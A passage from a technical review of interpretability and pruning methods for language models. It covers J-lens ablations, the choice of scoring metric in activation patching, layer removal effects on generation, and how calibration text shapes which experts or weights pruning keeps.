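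The rule also covers only the next token, whereas the J-lens picks up words that the model may produce much later. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' examples, the model completes a couplet whose first line ends in "night". At the start of the second line, the lens already shows "fight", the rhyme the model later uses. "Fight" is an unlikely next word at that point, so the rule wouldn't spare it. The poor results on sonnets, translation and summaries could therefore come partly from losing planned words rather than intermediate steps of an inference. The rule does protect a multiple-choice answer, because that answer is the next token.

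Agreement on the top token is also a coarse measure of damage to predictions on general text. If the probability of the right token falls from 90% to 40%, it may still rank first, even though its loss has risen by 0.81 nats. The top token can also change with almost no change in loss, as when two candidates at 31% and 30% swap ranks. So high agreement doesn't guarantee a small rise in average loss. Measuring the loss token by token on both kinds of text would give a fairer comparison.

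### Whether harder tasks are simply more fragile

Any disturbance of this size might hurt performance on two-hop questions and translation more than on sentiment classification. A model can choose correctly between "positive" and "negative" with a fairly noisy signal, but one early error in a translation can spoil the rest.

The random-direction control doesn't settle this, because removing random directions probably disturbs the model less than removing the J-lens directions. In a stream with 5,000 dimensions, ten random directions hold only 0.2% of the squared length on average, while the ten J-lens directions were chosen because the stream points strongly along them. Random removals are a fair comparison only if they are scaled up to the same size as the J-lens removals. The fourteen-task results are also compared with Haiku 4.5, which indicates how large the drops are but not whether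 another disturbance would have caused them.

In a separate experiment on open-ended writing, Gurnee and colleagues also found that removing more than ten directions or ablating later layers tended to make responses less coherent. Some of the damage that heavy ablation did to sonnets and summaries could therefore be a general loss of coherence. When they ablated only the earliest third of the layers where the J-space is active, graders rated the model's short stories only slightly worse.

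Several other results count against fragility as the whole explanation. MMLU isn't robust to everything, since Bick and colleagues brought a pruned Llama model down to chance on it by removing either of two heads that connect answers to their letters. GSM8K points the same way. A written solution gives errors more chances to build up than a direct answer does, yet it survived the ablation better. (Writing the steps also makes each one easier, so this evidence is suggestive only.)

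The swap experiments are stronger evidence because they produce specific wrong answers, which a general loss of ability would not. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French" while the model read the question. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the answers about the language changed almost every time, while the continuations were largely unaffected.

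They found a similar split with line lengths. A model that continues text with a fixed line width has to keep track of how many characters it has used. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed the model's answer to a question about line length from 46 to 65, but its line breaks stayed in the same place.

Another experiment used prompts that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model then had to name either the country described or a country *not* described. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier J-space layers barely affected the first task. On the second, it made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often, averaged over 63 such items. An equally large disturbance along the direction of another concept from the same category raised the error rate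 much less.

In that experiment, a researcher who scored only the naming task would have concluded that the direction was unnecessary. The size-matched control also makes it unlikely that avoiding a word is simply easier to disrupt. The experiment and the swaps together are good evidence that some inferences depend on specific J-space directions. The evidence is weaker for translation, summarisation and sonnets, where lost plans and reduced coherence remain plausible explanations.

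### Outside commentary and a test on an open model

Two of the invited commentators, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, accept that the ablation selectively impairs flexible reasoning. The experiments were based in part on their theory of how the brain shares information. They discuss the published results but ran no new experiments.

Nanda and two collaborators used 25 short texts to build a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They tested readouts and swaps but did not run the fourteen-task ablation. The lens recovered intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and in prompts with typing errors. Swaps also worked in the multilingual prompts. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimental mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model.

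Their two-hop results were ambiguous. Swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the model may never compute the two in sequence. The direction for "France" might be similar enough to the one for "Paris" that changing the country also changes the capital directly. Gurnee and colleagues had found evidence against this in Sonnet 4.5, where swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer. Nanda suspects that the Qwen results couldn't separate the two explanations because the facts Qwen could handle were too easy.

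Nanda finds the overall case for a store of intermediate concepts persuasive, but he regards the J-lens as a noisy approximation to that store. An ablation will remove only part of a concept. The lens also has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write, so for "photosynthesis" it shows only the fragment "phot". If a model can still do a task after J-space ablation, the task may therefore still depend on intermediate concepts that the ablation left in place.

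His group found a possible case of this in Qwen. Certain Chinese tokens, with meanings such as "what does this mean", ranked highly in the lens when the model read ambiguous sentences. Removing their directions had little effect, but pushing the stream in the opposite direction made the model less likely to recognise puns. For example, it answered "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with nutritional advice. The group treats the finding as preliminary because strong steering can also damage a model in other ways.

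## Choosing which output of the model to score

After choosing the tokens, a researcher still has to summarise the model's logits at those tokens as a number. There are several ways to do this, so two researchers can remove the same component, use the same prompts and still disagree about whether the component matters, because they scored different quantities.

### Six measures on one example

Suppose a model has to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in", and its whole vocabulary is "Paris", "Rome" and "the". The intact model gives them logits of 5, 3 and 1, which softmax turns into probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%.

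The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. With "Rome" as the wrong answer, it is 5 − 3 = 2. A researcher could instead use the probability of "Paris" or its natural logarithm, the log probability, which is −0.14 here. Log probability is next-token loss with the sign reversed.

KL divergence compares all the probabilities before and after the removal:

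KL = sum over all tokens of p(token) × ln(p(token) / q(token))

Here p is the intact model's probability and q is the damaged model's. Accuracy measures only whether the right answer has the highest score. In free generation, the model writes an answer one token at a time, and each token is added to the input for the next. The researcher then grades the finished text.

The table shows what happens to the first five measures when a researcher removes one of four imaginary components.

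| What the component did | Logits without it (Paris, Rome, the) | Logit difference | Log probability | Probability | KL | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Intact model) | 5, 3, 1 | 2 | −0.14 | 86.7% | 0 | Paris |
| Raised "Paris" by 1.5 | 3.5, 3, 1 | 0.5 | −0.52 | 59.2% | 0.18 | Paris |
| Raised both cities by 5 | 0, −2, 1 | 2 | −1.35 | 25.9% | 1.13 | the |
| Lowered "Paris" by 2 | 7, 3, 1 | 4 | −0.02 | 98.0% | 0.14 | Paris |
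| Raised "Rome" by 2, lowered "the" by 2 | 5, 1, 3 | 4 | −0.14 | 86.7% | 0.20 | Paris |

Accuracy misses the first component, because "Paris" still ranks first without it. The other measures all register the damage.

The second component raises the probability of city names in general but doesn't affect which city the model favors. Removing it leaves the logit difference unchanged, while the other measures show severe damage. This is useful to someone studying how the model recalls facts about landmarks, who would want to exclude this component, but it is a flaw for an engineer deciding what to delete.

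Removing either of the last two components gives the same logit difference, 4. But removing the third raises the log probability of "Paris", while removing the fourth lowers that of "Rome" without raising that of "Paris". KL divergence is positive in all four cases, so it can't distinguish a component that helps from one that hurts.

Free generation doesn't fit in the table because it depends on what the model writes after the first token. Without the second component, the model starts with "the" and might continue with "French capital, Paris", which a lenient grader would accept even though the first token was wrong. A model that starts with "Paris" might also contradict itself later.

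### Factual recall measured in two ways

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the choice of measure affects results in practice. Activation patching takes three runs. In the first, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as the one about the Eiffel Tower, and saves the components' outputs. The second run uses a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces one component's output with the one saved from the clean run. If "Paris" scores higher in the third run than in the second, that component probably carries information about the landmark. Patching in this direction restores a component instead of removing it, but the researcher faces the same choice of what to score.

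Zhang and Nanda re-examined the claim by Meng and colleagues that models recall facts in the MLPs at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL and, at each position, patched five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They then added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

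| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to the subject's tokens | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the subject is replaced, the last token looks more than four times as important as the middle ones by probability, but only slightly more important by logit difference. With noise, the two measures rank the two positions in opposite order. Each row used the same model, prompts and patches, so only the measure can explain the difference. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with other numbers of layers and in a larger model, GPT-J.

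A likely reason is that probability depends exponentially on the logits, which exaggerates the contrast between large and small effects. Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 1% in the corrupted run. A patch that adds 2 to its logit raises it to 6.9%, and a patch that adds 4 raises it to 35.5%. The second effect is twice the first in logits but almost six times as large in percentage points. A sharp peak in a plot of probabilities is therefore weak evidence that the model does the computation in one place, though this doesn't show that 1.22 is the true ratio.

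### Components that push against the right answer

Some attention heads consistently lower the score of the right answer. Two of them, 10.7 and 11.10 (layer and head number), are in the GPT-2 small circuit that names the recipient of an object. Zhang and Nanda detected both using logit difference, but using probability they missed 11.10 when they corrupted the prompts by replacing a name.

In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points on average. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean of all heads, which put the lower cutoff at −2.7 points. Head 11.10 scored −2.2, so it was missed. To be detected, it would have had to lower the name's average probability from 3% to below 0.3%.

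When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the input with noise, the right name still had a probability of 13%, and scoring by probability detected both heads. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.05%. Scoring by probability then missed both heads, while scoring by logit difference still found them.

Ablation has the opposite problem. Removing a harmful component from an intact model raises the probability of the right answer, but if that probability is already 99%, it can rise by only one percentage point. Log probability has no floor, so it would avoid the problem with head 11.10, but it can't rise above zero. In the toy example, removing the component that lowered "Paris" doubled the logit difference but raised the log probability by only 0.12. So a researcher who measures loss only on tokens the intact model predicts almost perfectly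 will hardly notice harmful components.

### Where logit difference and KL divergence mislead

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference in general, partly because it cancels out the effect of components that raise every candidate's logit equally. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most when measures disagree, but they describe a case where breaking the model improves the score.

Suppose that on the corrupted prompt about the Colosseum, the model gives "Paris" a logit of 3 and "Rome" a logit of 5, so the logit difference is −2, compared with +2 in the clean run. Researchers usually rescale this difference so that the corrupted run is at 0 and the clean run is at 1. If a patch breaks the model so that every token has the same logit, the difference is 0, which rescales to 0.5, as if the patch had restored half of the model's knowledge. Yet with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the probability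 of "Paris" would be only 0.002%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the scores of the individual answers as well as the difference between them.

If a multiple-choice question has four options, subtracting one wrong option's logit from the right option's misses any component that works by suppressing the other two. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) instead compares the change in the right option's logit with the change in the average logit of all four. A component can then score well by lowering the wrong options' logits, even if it never raises the right one's.

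KL divergence doesn't require choosing a wrong answer, and in Zhang and Nanda's experiments it detected both of the harmful heads under either corruption. But it can give a high score to a patch that moves the output in the wrong direction. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) makes this point about experiments that measure only how far a patch moves the output from the corrupted run. In the toy example, moving the output all the way from the Colosseum prompt's probabilities to the Eiffel Tower prompt's gives a divergence of 1.50. A patch that made "the" the most likely next word, with logits of 1, 3 and 5 for "Paris", "Rome" and "the", would score 1.90, higher than a perfect restoration.

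The remedy in *What Drives Representation Steering?* is to subtract the distance from the target:

directional KL = KL(corrupted || patched) − KL(clean || patched)

The perfect restoration now scores 1.50 and the patch that favours "the" scores −1.50. The experiments themselves looked for the components through which an added vector makes a model refuse requests. Directional KL and logit difference gave similar results in these experiments, so logit difference was an adequate substitute, but the two measures may not agree on a capability with many possible answers.

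### Measures for searching and for confirming

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two stages of an investigation. In the exploratory stage, a researcher tests components one at a time to see which might be involved in a behaviour. In the confirmatory stage, the researcher tests a whole proposed circuit at once to see whether it accounts for the behaviour.

For exploration, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a continuous measure that is roughly linear in the logits, such as logit difference. Accuracy is a poor choice because most answers depend on several contributions. Suppose the right answer's logit leads by 2, and three components each add 0.8 to that lead. Removing any one leaves a lead of 1.2, so accuracy doesn't change and none of them appears to matter. Removing all three turns the lead into a deficit of 0.4. If a researcher removes them one by one without restoring them, accuracy drops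 only at the third removal, so only the last component appears to matter.

They show the same effect in GPT-2 medium with a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. When they patched different layers, the rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 but didn't reflect any of the other changes. A modest increase in logit difference around layer 17 produced a jump in probability. After that, probability and log probability levelled off because the right answer was already the model's top prediction.

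Accuracy is better suited to confirming a circuit, because whether the circuit can do the task alone is a yes-or-no question. Heimersheim and Nanda expect all reasonable measures to agree at that stage. They still suggest computing several, since running the model takes far more compute than calculating another score, and agreement between measures is stronger evidence than any single measure.

*Weight Patching* found such agreement for a behaviour that no single token can represent. It studies how models follow instructions that apply to the whole answer, such as writing entirely in capital letters or using no commas. The researchers found a direction in the residual stream that separates prompts with the instruction from prompts without it. They then replaced components' activations in a base model with those from its instruction-tuned version. For the later components, they measured the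 effect both by projection onto a vector and by how close the next-token probabilities came to the tuned model's in KL divergence. The two measures picked out similar patterns of components.

This agreement is reassuring because one measure uses the model's internal state and the other uses its output. But the researchers kept only the six instructions for which adding the direction reliably changed the model's behaviour. The two measures are more likely to agree in those cases than for a behaviour with no clear direction.

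### Removing layers from models that choose or write answers

All the measures so far except free generation use the model's output at one position. For engineers who want to delete whole layers, the more important choice is often whether the test requires the model to generate text.

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in three ways. Two used likelihood, either comparing the probabilities of the answer options or scoring the probabilities of the tokens in a continuation. The third let the model generate text until it gave an answer. Under both likelihood measures, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the models generated their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in the score. Song and colleagues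 conclude that likelihood greatly underestimates how fragile a damaged model is, and that reasoning over several steps needs the full depth of the network.

The first conclusion is well supported, because the questions were the same in every case. The second doesn't follow, because a model can rank an answer first among the options and still not write it. For example, without the toy component that raised both cities' scores, "Paris" still scores higher than "Rome", so the model would pass a test that compares only the cities, even though it would write "the".

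Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, found that real models choose an answer and raise its score in separate steps. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, patching showed that layer 24 largely settled which option letter the model would choose. Layers 26 and 29 then increased that letter's score the most. Without example questions in the prompt, the model chose among the letters about as accurately, but its chosen letter no longer took nearly all of the probability. Removing a late layer could therefore leave the choice among the letters intact while letting some other token overtake the chosen letter. For reasons like this, Wiegreffe and colleagues used both logits, to see what each component adds, and probabilities, to see whether the answer stands out from the rest of the vocabulary.

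Likelihood scoring may also explain why two studies of retrieval disagree. Song and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the dictionary task from Bick and colleagues and scored it by likelihood. Accuracy stayed near perfect when they removed any one layer beyond the first few, but Bick and colleagues had found a large drop from removing a single head in layer 17. The difference could also come from a smaller dictionary in Song and colleagues' test, since near-perfect scores suggest an easy version of the task.

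Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, had already found that deep layers are dispensable for some benchmarks. They removed blocks of neighbouring layers, choosing the block whose input and output vectors pointed in the most similar directions. They then usually retrained the model briefly on web text, a step they call healing. The Llama-2 models kept most of their MMLU accuracy until about half of the layers had been removed, at which point it fell abruptly to chance. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral-7B and about 20% for models from the Qwen family.

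In the healed models, loss on web text rose slowly and smoothly, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Average loss therefore didn't show that the model had lost the ability to answer these questions. However, removing even a few deep layers raised the loss, while having no visible effect on MMLU accuracy.

To find out what those layers had contributed, Gromov and colleagues compared two hypotheses. Deep layers might be needed for reasoning, or they might be needed whenever the model writes many tokens before answering. They tested the pruned Llama-2-70B on four kinds of question:

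| How the model answers | Holds up at first | Declines from the first removal |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an option directly | MMLU | HellaSwag |
| Writes out its reasoning first | MMLU with written reasoning | GSM8K |

MMLU with written reasoning held up, though both tasks in the bottom row should have declined at once if writing were the problem. HellaSwag declined even though the model didn't have to write anything. Gromov and colleagues take this as initial evidence that the task matters more than the amount of text. However, the intact model scored only about 43% on MMLU with written reasoning, compared with 69% without it, so its score had less room to fall before reaching 25%.

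It's harder to say why written MMLU answers survived here but not for Song and colleagues. Llama-2-70B has 80 layers, more than twice as many as the other models, so each layer probably matters less. Healing can also restore a model's ability to produce and finish an answer, and Song and colleagues report no such retraining. The Llama-2-70B prompts also included worked examples, which show a damaged model what an answer should look like. All three would protect the form of an answer, so the results are compatible if much of the damage Song and colleagues measured was to form.

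### When written answers collapse

On GSM8K, Song and colleagues found that removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy, the fraction of problems solved, by more than 0.5 in the worst cases. They then removed the heads of layer 35 one at a time. Most removals barely changed accuracy, but removing any one of a few heads, which they call reasoning heads, lowered it by about 0.6. Heads that share some of their weights had similar effects.

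Ablating one head can cause a drop in accuracy as large as 0.6 without any loss of reasoning. The model might find the right number but write it in a form that the grading program doesn't recognise. It might keep writing after its answer, so that the program misses it. Or it might make one early slip and build on it. If an ablation adds a 1% chance of a fatal slip at each token of a 100-token solution, only 0.99^100, or 37%, of the solutions that would have been right remain right. A model with 90% accuracy would fall to 33%, a drop of 0.57, although it still handled 99% of the tokens correctly.

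These explanations are especially plausible for layer 35, the model's last layer, because only that layer's MLP and the conversion to logits come after its heads. A head there can't pass an intermediate result to a later layer, so it can affect the reasoning only through tokens that the model writes and reads back. Gromov and colleagues found that in most of their models, blocks that included the final layer changed the stream far more than other deep blocks did, and they advise never removing that layer. Removing a head that every written token depends on would ruin the model's GSM8K answers along with everything else it writes.

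Song and colleagues found much smaller effects in a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model. Removing the most important single head lowered accuracy by about 0.03 in layer 12, 0.015 in layer 18 and 0.008 in layer 30. On the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems, a drop of 0.008 is about 11 problems, and the largest drop among 32 heads could easily be that big by chance. So a single decisive head near the output may be peculiar to Qwen3-8B.

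Scoring only the start of an answer removes most of the problems with form. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) checked only the first token of the answer on 200 simple arithmetic problems. Removing layers still damaged performance, and the layers that mattered tended to be the ones whose removal lowered GSM8K scores. Summaries of news articles, which also require a lot of writing, held up fairly well except when a removal made the text degenerate in general. So at least part of the GSM8K collapse from removing whole layers is probably a real loss of arithmetic. The result is weaker evidence about a single head in the final layer, and a model could also miss the first token because it no longer writes numbers properly.

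A more complete check would start from solutions that the intact model got right. The researcher gives the damaged model one of these solutions as input and scores its prediction of each calculated number, given the correct text up to that point. An early slip then can't spread, because the model never continues from its own mistakes. As a control, the model copies out a finished solution of similar length and format, which requires writing and stopping but no calculation. The likely explanations predict different results:

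| Cause of the collapse | Calculated numbers in a supplied solution | Copying a finished solution |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do the calculation | Often wrong | Correct |
| The model has lost the format or doesn't stop | Correct | Malformed or endless |
| Rare slips build up | Nearly always correct | Fails more often as the text gets longer |

Both tests have flaws. A supplied solution tells the model which steps to take, so a model that could no longer plan might still do well. Letting the model write each step itself, and correcting that step before it writes the next, would test planning too. Copying depends on retrieval, so a head that fetches numbers from the prompt would fail the copying control for a reason unrelated to format.

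Wiegreffe and colleagues built a control of this kind for multiple choice. Their prompts state that corn is yellow, ask what colour corn is and list four lettered colours to choose from. Every model they tested could write the colour without options, so any failure to pick the right letter must have come from the format. During the training of Olmo 7B, accuracy on this task rose from near chance to near 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000, while the model still did poorly on harder benchmarks. Running the same control on an ablated model would show whether a fall in its MMLU score reflects missing knowledge or only trouble choosing the right letter.

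## Choosing the text on which components are tested

An engineer who prunes a model uses text twice, first to choose which parts to remove and then to measure how well the smaller model works. The text for the first step, called calibration data, is usually a small sample of general text, such as Wikipedia articles or pages from C4, a public collection of web text. If a capability hardly occurs in that sample, the pruning method has no basis for keeping the components behind it. Scoring the right tokens and outputs in the second step will reveal the damage only after those components have been removed.

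### How calibration text decides a component's score

Many pruning methods never compute a loss. They run the intact model on the calibration text, record how active each part is and remove the least active parts. Wanda, a method that Sun and colleagues published in 2023, does this for individual weights, which are smaller units than heads or neurons. The weight that connects input j to output i gets the score

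score_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

Here W_ij is the weight, and ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over all calibration tokens. For each output, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores.

Suppose two neurons feed the same output through weights of equal size, and the calibration text is 1,000 tokens from web pages. The first neuron has an activation of 0.5 on every token, so its norm is √(1,000 × 0.5²), or 15.8. The second has an activation of 6 on arithmetic tokens and 0 on all others. If the text has two arithmetic tokens, the second neuron's norm is √(2 × 6²), or 8.5. If the text has none, the neuron's norm and its weight's score are both zero, however large the weight is. On mathematics text with 100 arithmetic tokens, the second neuron's norm would be 60, and its weight would rank above the first neuron's.

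Squaring the activations gives more importance to neurons that fire rarely but strongly. With two arithmetic tokens, the second neuron's average activation is about a fortieth of the first's, but its norm is more than half the first's. Dilution therefore affects Wanda less than it affects an ordinary average. However, Wanda doesn't protect a neuron that stays inactive throughout the calibration text.

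The same is true of scores for whole experts in mixture-of-experts models. EASY-EP, a method that Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, propose, gives expert i the score

score_i = sum over tokens t of g_it × ‖e_it‖ × (1 − s_t)

The router's weight for expert i at token t is g_it, and e_it is the expert's output vector. The last factor uses s_t, the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after the experts add their outputs, so tokens where the experts change the stream's direction count for more. The weight g_it is zero whenever the router doesn't choose expert i, so an expert that the router never chooses on the calibration text scores zero.

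### Experts that a few mathematics problems select

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer. Dong and colleagues ranked its experts by the total weight the router gave them on competition mathematics, science questions and programming tasks. The top 16 experts in each layer mostly differed between the three subjects. The top 128 overlapped more, but many were still on only one subject's list.

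To find out whether the model needed these specialised experts, they removed the ones that were in the top 128 for one subject and not for the others. These are the scores in percent:

| Experts removed | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
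| Programming only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Each removal did by far the most damage to its own subject, which is good evidence of specificity. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 10-point fall is about three problems, but the same pattern appears in all three subjects. The model still solved two thirds of the AIME problems, so much of its mathematical ability must depend on experts that it also uses for other subjects.

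Selecting the experts takes few examples. For programming, five examples identified over 90% of the important experts, and 25 identified 99%. For mathematics, Dong and colleagues used 25 examples from each of four competitions to select 128 experts per layer, and any two of the four selections shared over 84% of their experts. Two random selections of 128 experts out of 256 would share 50% on average, so 84% is about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The four competitions use similar problems, so this overlap doesn't show whether the same experts handle school arithmetic or proofs.

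What the examples contain matters a great deal. The standard calibration set had problems from the subject together with the model's own full answers. Dong and colleagues compared it with other kinds of text, removing half of the experts each time:

| Calibration text | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems and the model's answers | 79.2 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| Problems only | 66.0 | 50.9 | 70.8 |
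| Pretraining text on the same subject | 29.3 | 38.3 | 66.2 |
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.9 |
| None (random removal) | 8.3 | 21.0 | 35.0 |

Text about mathematics was a poor substitute for text in which the model solves problems. Ranking experts by their activity on web pages gave worse results than choosing which experts to remove at random, probably because the experts needed for reasoning rank at the bottom on ordinary prose and so are more likely to be removed than by random choice.

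Web calibration may have removed more than mathematical experts, because the model that scored zero on AIME also failed at programming, and its GPQA score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Dong and colleagues suggest that pruning can damage a reasoning model's ability to write at length while leaving its knowledge of a subject in place. A model that can't finish a long solution would get nothing right on AIME, even if it knew the mathematics.

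### Pruning one model with two kinds of text

A score computed separately for each expert ignores overlap between experts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMP-MoE*, choose the experts to keep one at a time instead. At each step, their method adds the expert that does most to reproduce the layer's original output on the calibration text. The gain from adding expert e is

gain_e = 2(R · V_e) − ‖V_e‖²

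V_e is everything the expert contributes over the calibration tokens, and R is the part of the layer's output that the experts chosen so far don't reproduce. The method recomputes the gains after every choice.

Suppose that experts A and B both contribute the same vector, with a squared length of 1, and that C contributes a vector at right angles to it, with a squared length of 2. A and B each have an initial gain of 3, and C has an initial gain of 2. Keeping the two experts with the highest initial gains, A and B, leaves an error of 2. Once A has been chosen, however, B's gain falls to 1 while C's stays at 2, and keeping A and C leaves an error of 1. An expert that contributes nothing on the calibration text has a gain of zero at every step, so this refinement can't prevent its removal either.

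Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, and removed half of them. Their default calibration set was 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. For a separate test, they used the same amount of text from a collection of mathematics exercises. These are the shares of GSM8K problems that the models solved:

| Calibration text | Pruning method | GSM8K |
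|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | – | 0.891 |
| WikiText-2 | OMP-MoE | 0.531 |
| WikiText-2 | NAEE | 0.236 |
| Mathematics | OMP-MoE | 0.898 |
| Mathematics | REAP | 0.895 |
| Mathematics | EASY-EP | 0.888 |

With WikiText-2, the best of the five rival methods was NAEE, which also tries to reproduce each layer's output. REAP and EASY-EP score every expert once. With mathematics text, the three methods that Li and colleagues compared were within 0.01 of each other and of the full model. The gap between 0.898 and 0.891 is about nine of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, which could easily be chance. Changing the text changed OMP-MoE's result by 0.367, far more than changing the method did once the text was suitable.

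The loss was hard to detect from standard benchmarks. With pruning calibrated on WikiText-2, the model's average accuracy on eight general tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, fell from 68.2% to 64.3%, a relative loss of 6%, compared with 40% on GSM8K.

Calibrating on a larger amount of general text didn't clearly help. Going from 64 to 256 sequences of WikiText-2 left the average over eight tasks almost unchanged at 63.8%, though MMLU rose from 60.5% to 69.8% and several other tasks got worse. Li and colleagues also tried calibrating on code. With half its experts removed, the model solved 89.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, compared with 93.3% for the full model.

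### A case where web text was enough

A company that prunes a general assistant often can't know what its users will ask. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 32 experts per layer. For each layer, they looked for the subset of experts that best reproduced the original output on the calibration text.

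Salim and colleagues compared C4, a collection of web text, with MATH, a set of competition problems, as the text for choosing which components to prune. They then tested the pruned models on multiple-choice questions. On MathQA, a mathematics test, accuracy was 40.8% with MATH and 38.9% with C4. On MMLU, it was 58.5% with MATH and 61.7% with C4. A private collection of varied text in Traditional Chinese came close to the better source on both tests. They conclude that broad text resembling the pretraining data can match or beat text from the target task.

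These preliminary results seem to contradict the collapse of DeepSeek-R1 after calibration on web pages. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. MathQA and MMLU don't require a long written solution, and pruning tends to harm multiple-choice answering less than writing. An expert in a layer of 32 may also handle a wider range of text than an expert in a layer of 256, so web text is more likely to activate it at least occasionally.

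Every pruned model in the comparison did better than the intact one, which scored 36.5% on MathQA and 56.3% on MMLU. Removing experts is unlikely to add mathematical knowledge, so the intact model may have handled the test format badly. If so, part of the difference between calibration sets could also come from format.

Salim and colleagues found little benefit from enlarging the calibration set beyond a small size when they kept 24 of the 32 experts. Calibrating on English text alone also worked well for questions in seven languages when they pruned moderately, but it became riskier when they removed more experts. This may be because moderate pruning mostly removes experts that no language needs, while heavier pruning has to remove experts that some languages need.

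### Pruning individual weights

Calibration text affects which weights pruning removes even in dense models. These models have no router, so every token passes through every neuron, but different neurons respond to different inputs.

He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, compressed Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with two pruning methods and two quantization methods. They calibrated on WikiText or on questions about common sense, mathematics or code. The table shows Llama with half its weights removed by SparseGPT. Accuracy is in percent, and lower perplexity is better.

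| Calibration text | Perplexity | Common sense | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 20.15 | 41.85 | 19.18 | 15.34 |
| CommonsenseQA | 22.42 | 45.23 | 17.45 | 13.76 |
| MathQA | 23.87 | 39.62 | 23.56 | 14.21 |
| CodeQA | 23.14 | 38.95 | 16.82 | 19.28 |

For each of the three capabilities, the matching text gave the best result. WikiText was best only for perplexity. This pattern held for both models and all four compression methods. The perplexity test favours WikiText, because He and colleagues measured perplexity partly on text from the same source.

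The effect grows as more weights go. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, removed up to 60% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured retention, the pruned model's score as a percentage of the intact model's, and averaged it over the benchmarks for each capability. All calibration sets had 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The balanced set took a quarter of its sequences from each of four kinds of text: general, common sense, code and mathematics. These are some of the results with SparseGPT at 60%:

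| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Balanced | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

With components tested on C4, the model kept 84% of its common-sense performance but almost none of its ability to write code. Replacing three quarters of the general text lowered scores on the general benchmarks by only one point and raised the code score by 52. Someone measuring only common sense would have missed how much the choice of text matters.

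Average retention across the four capabilities, weighted equally, was 18.8 points higher with the balanced set than with C4. At 30% sparsity the gap was only 4.6 points. This may be why He and colleagues, who removed 50% of the weights, found C4 slightly better than WikiText for code, while Xu and colleagues found C4 worse than Wikipedia at 60%. The balanced set also did better than C4 on benchmarks that weren't used to build it, so its advantage doesn't come only from closely matching the test questions.

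Keeping better weights explains only part of these gains. After removing a weight, SparseGPT also uses the calibration text to adjust the remaining weights to compensate, while Wanda leaves them unchanged. With Wanda at 60%, code retention was 1.3% with C4 and 14.7% with the balanced set. This gain is far smaller than SparseGPT's, so a large part of SparseGPT's 52-point gain may come from the adjustment. Wanda's results are better evidence about which weights code depends on, but they are also hard to interpret because Wanda does heavy damage overall.

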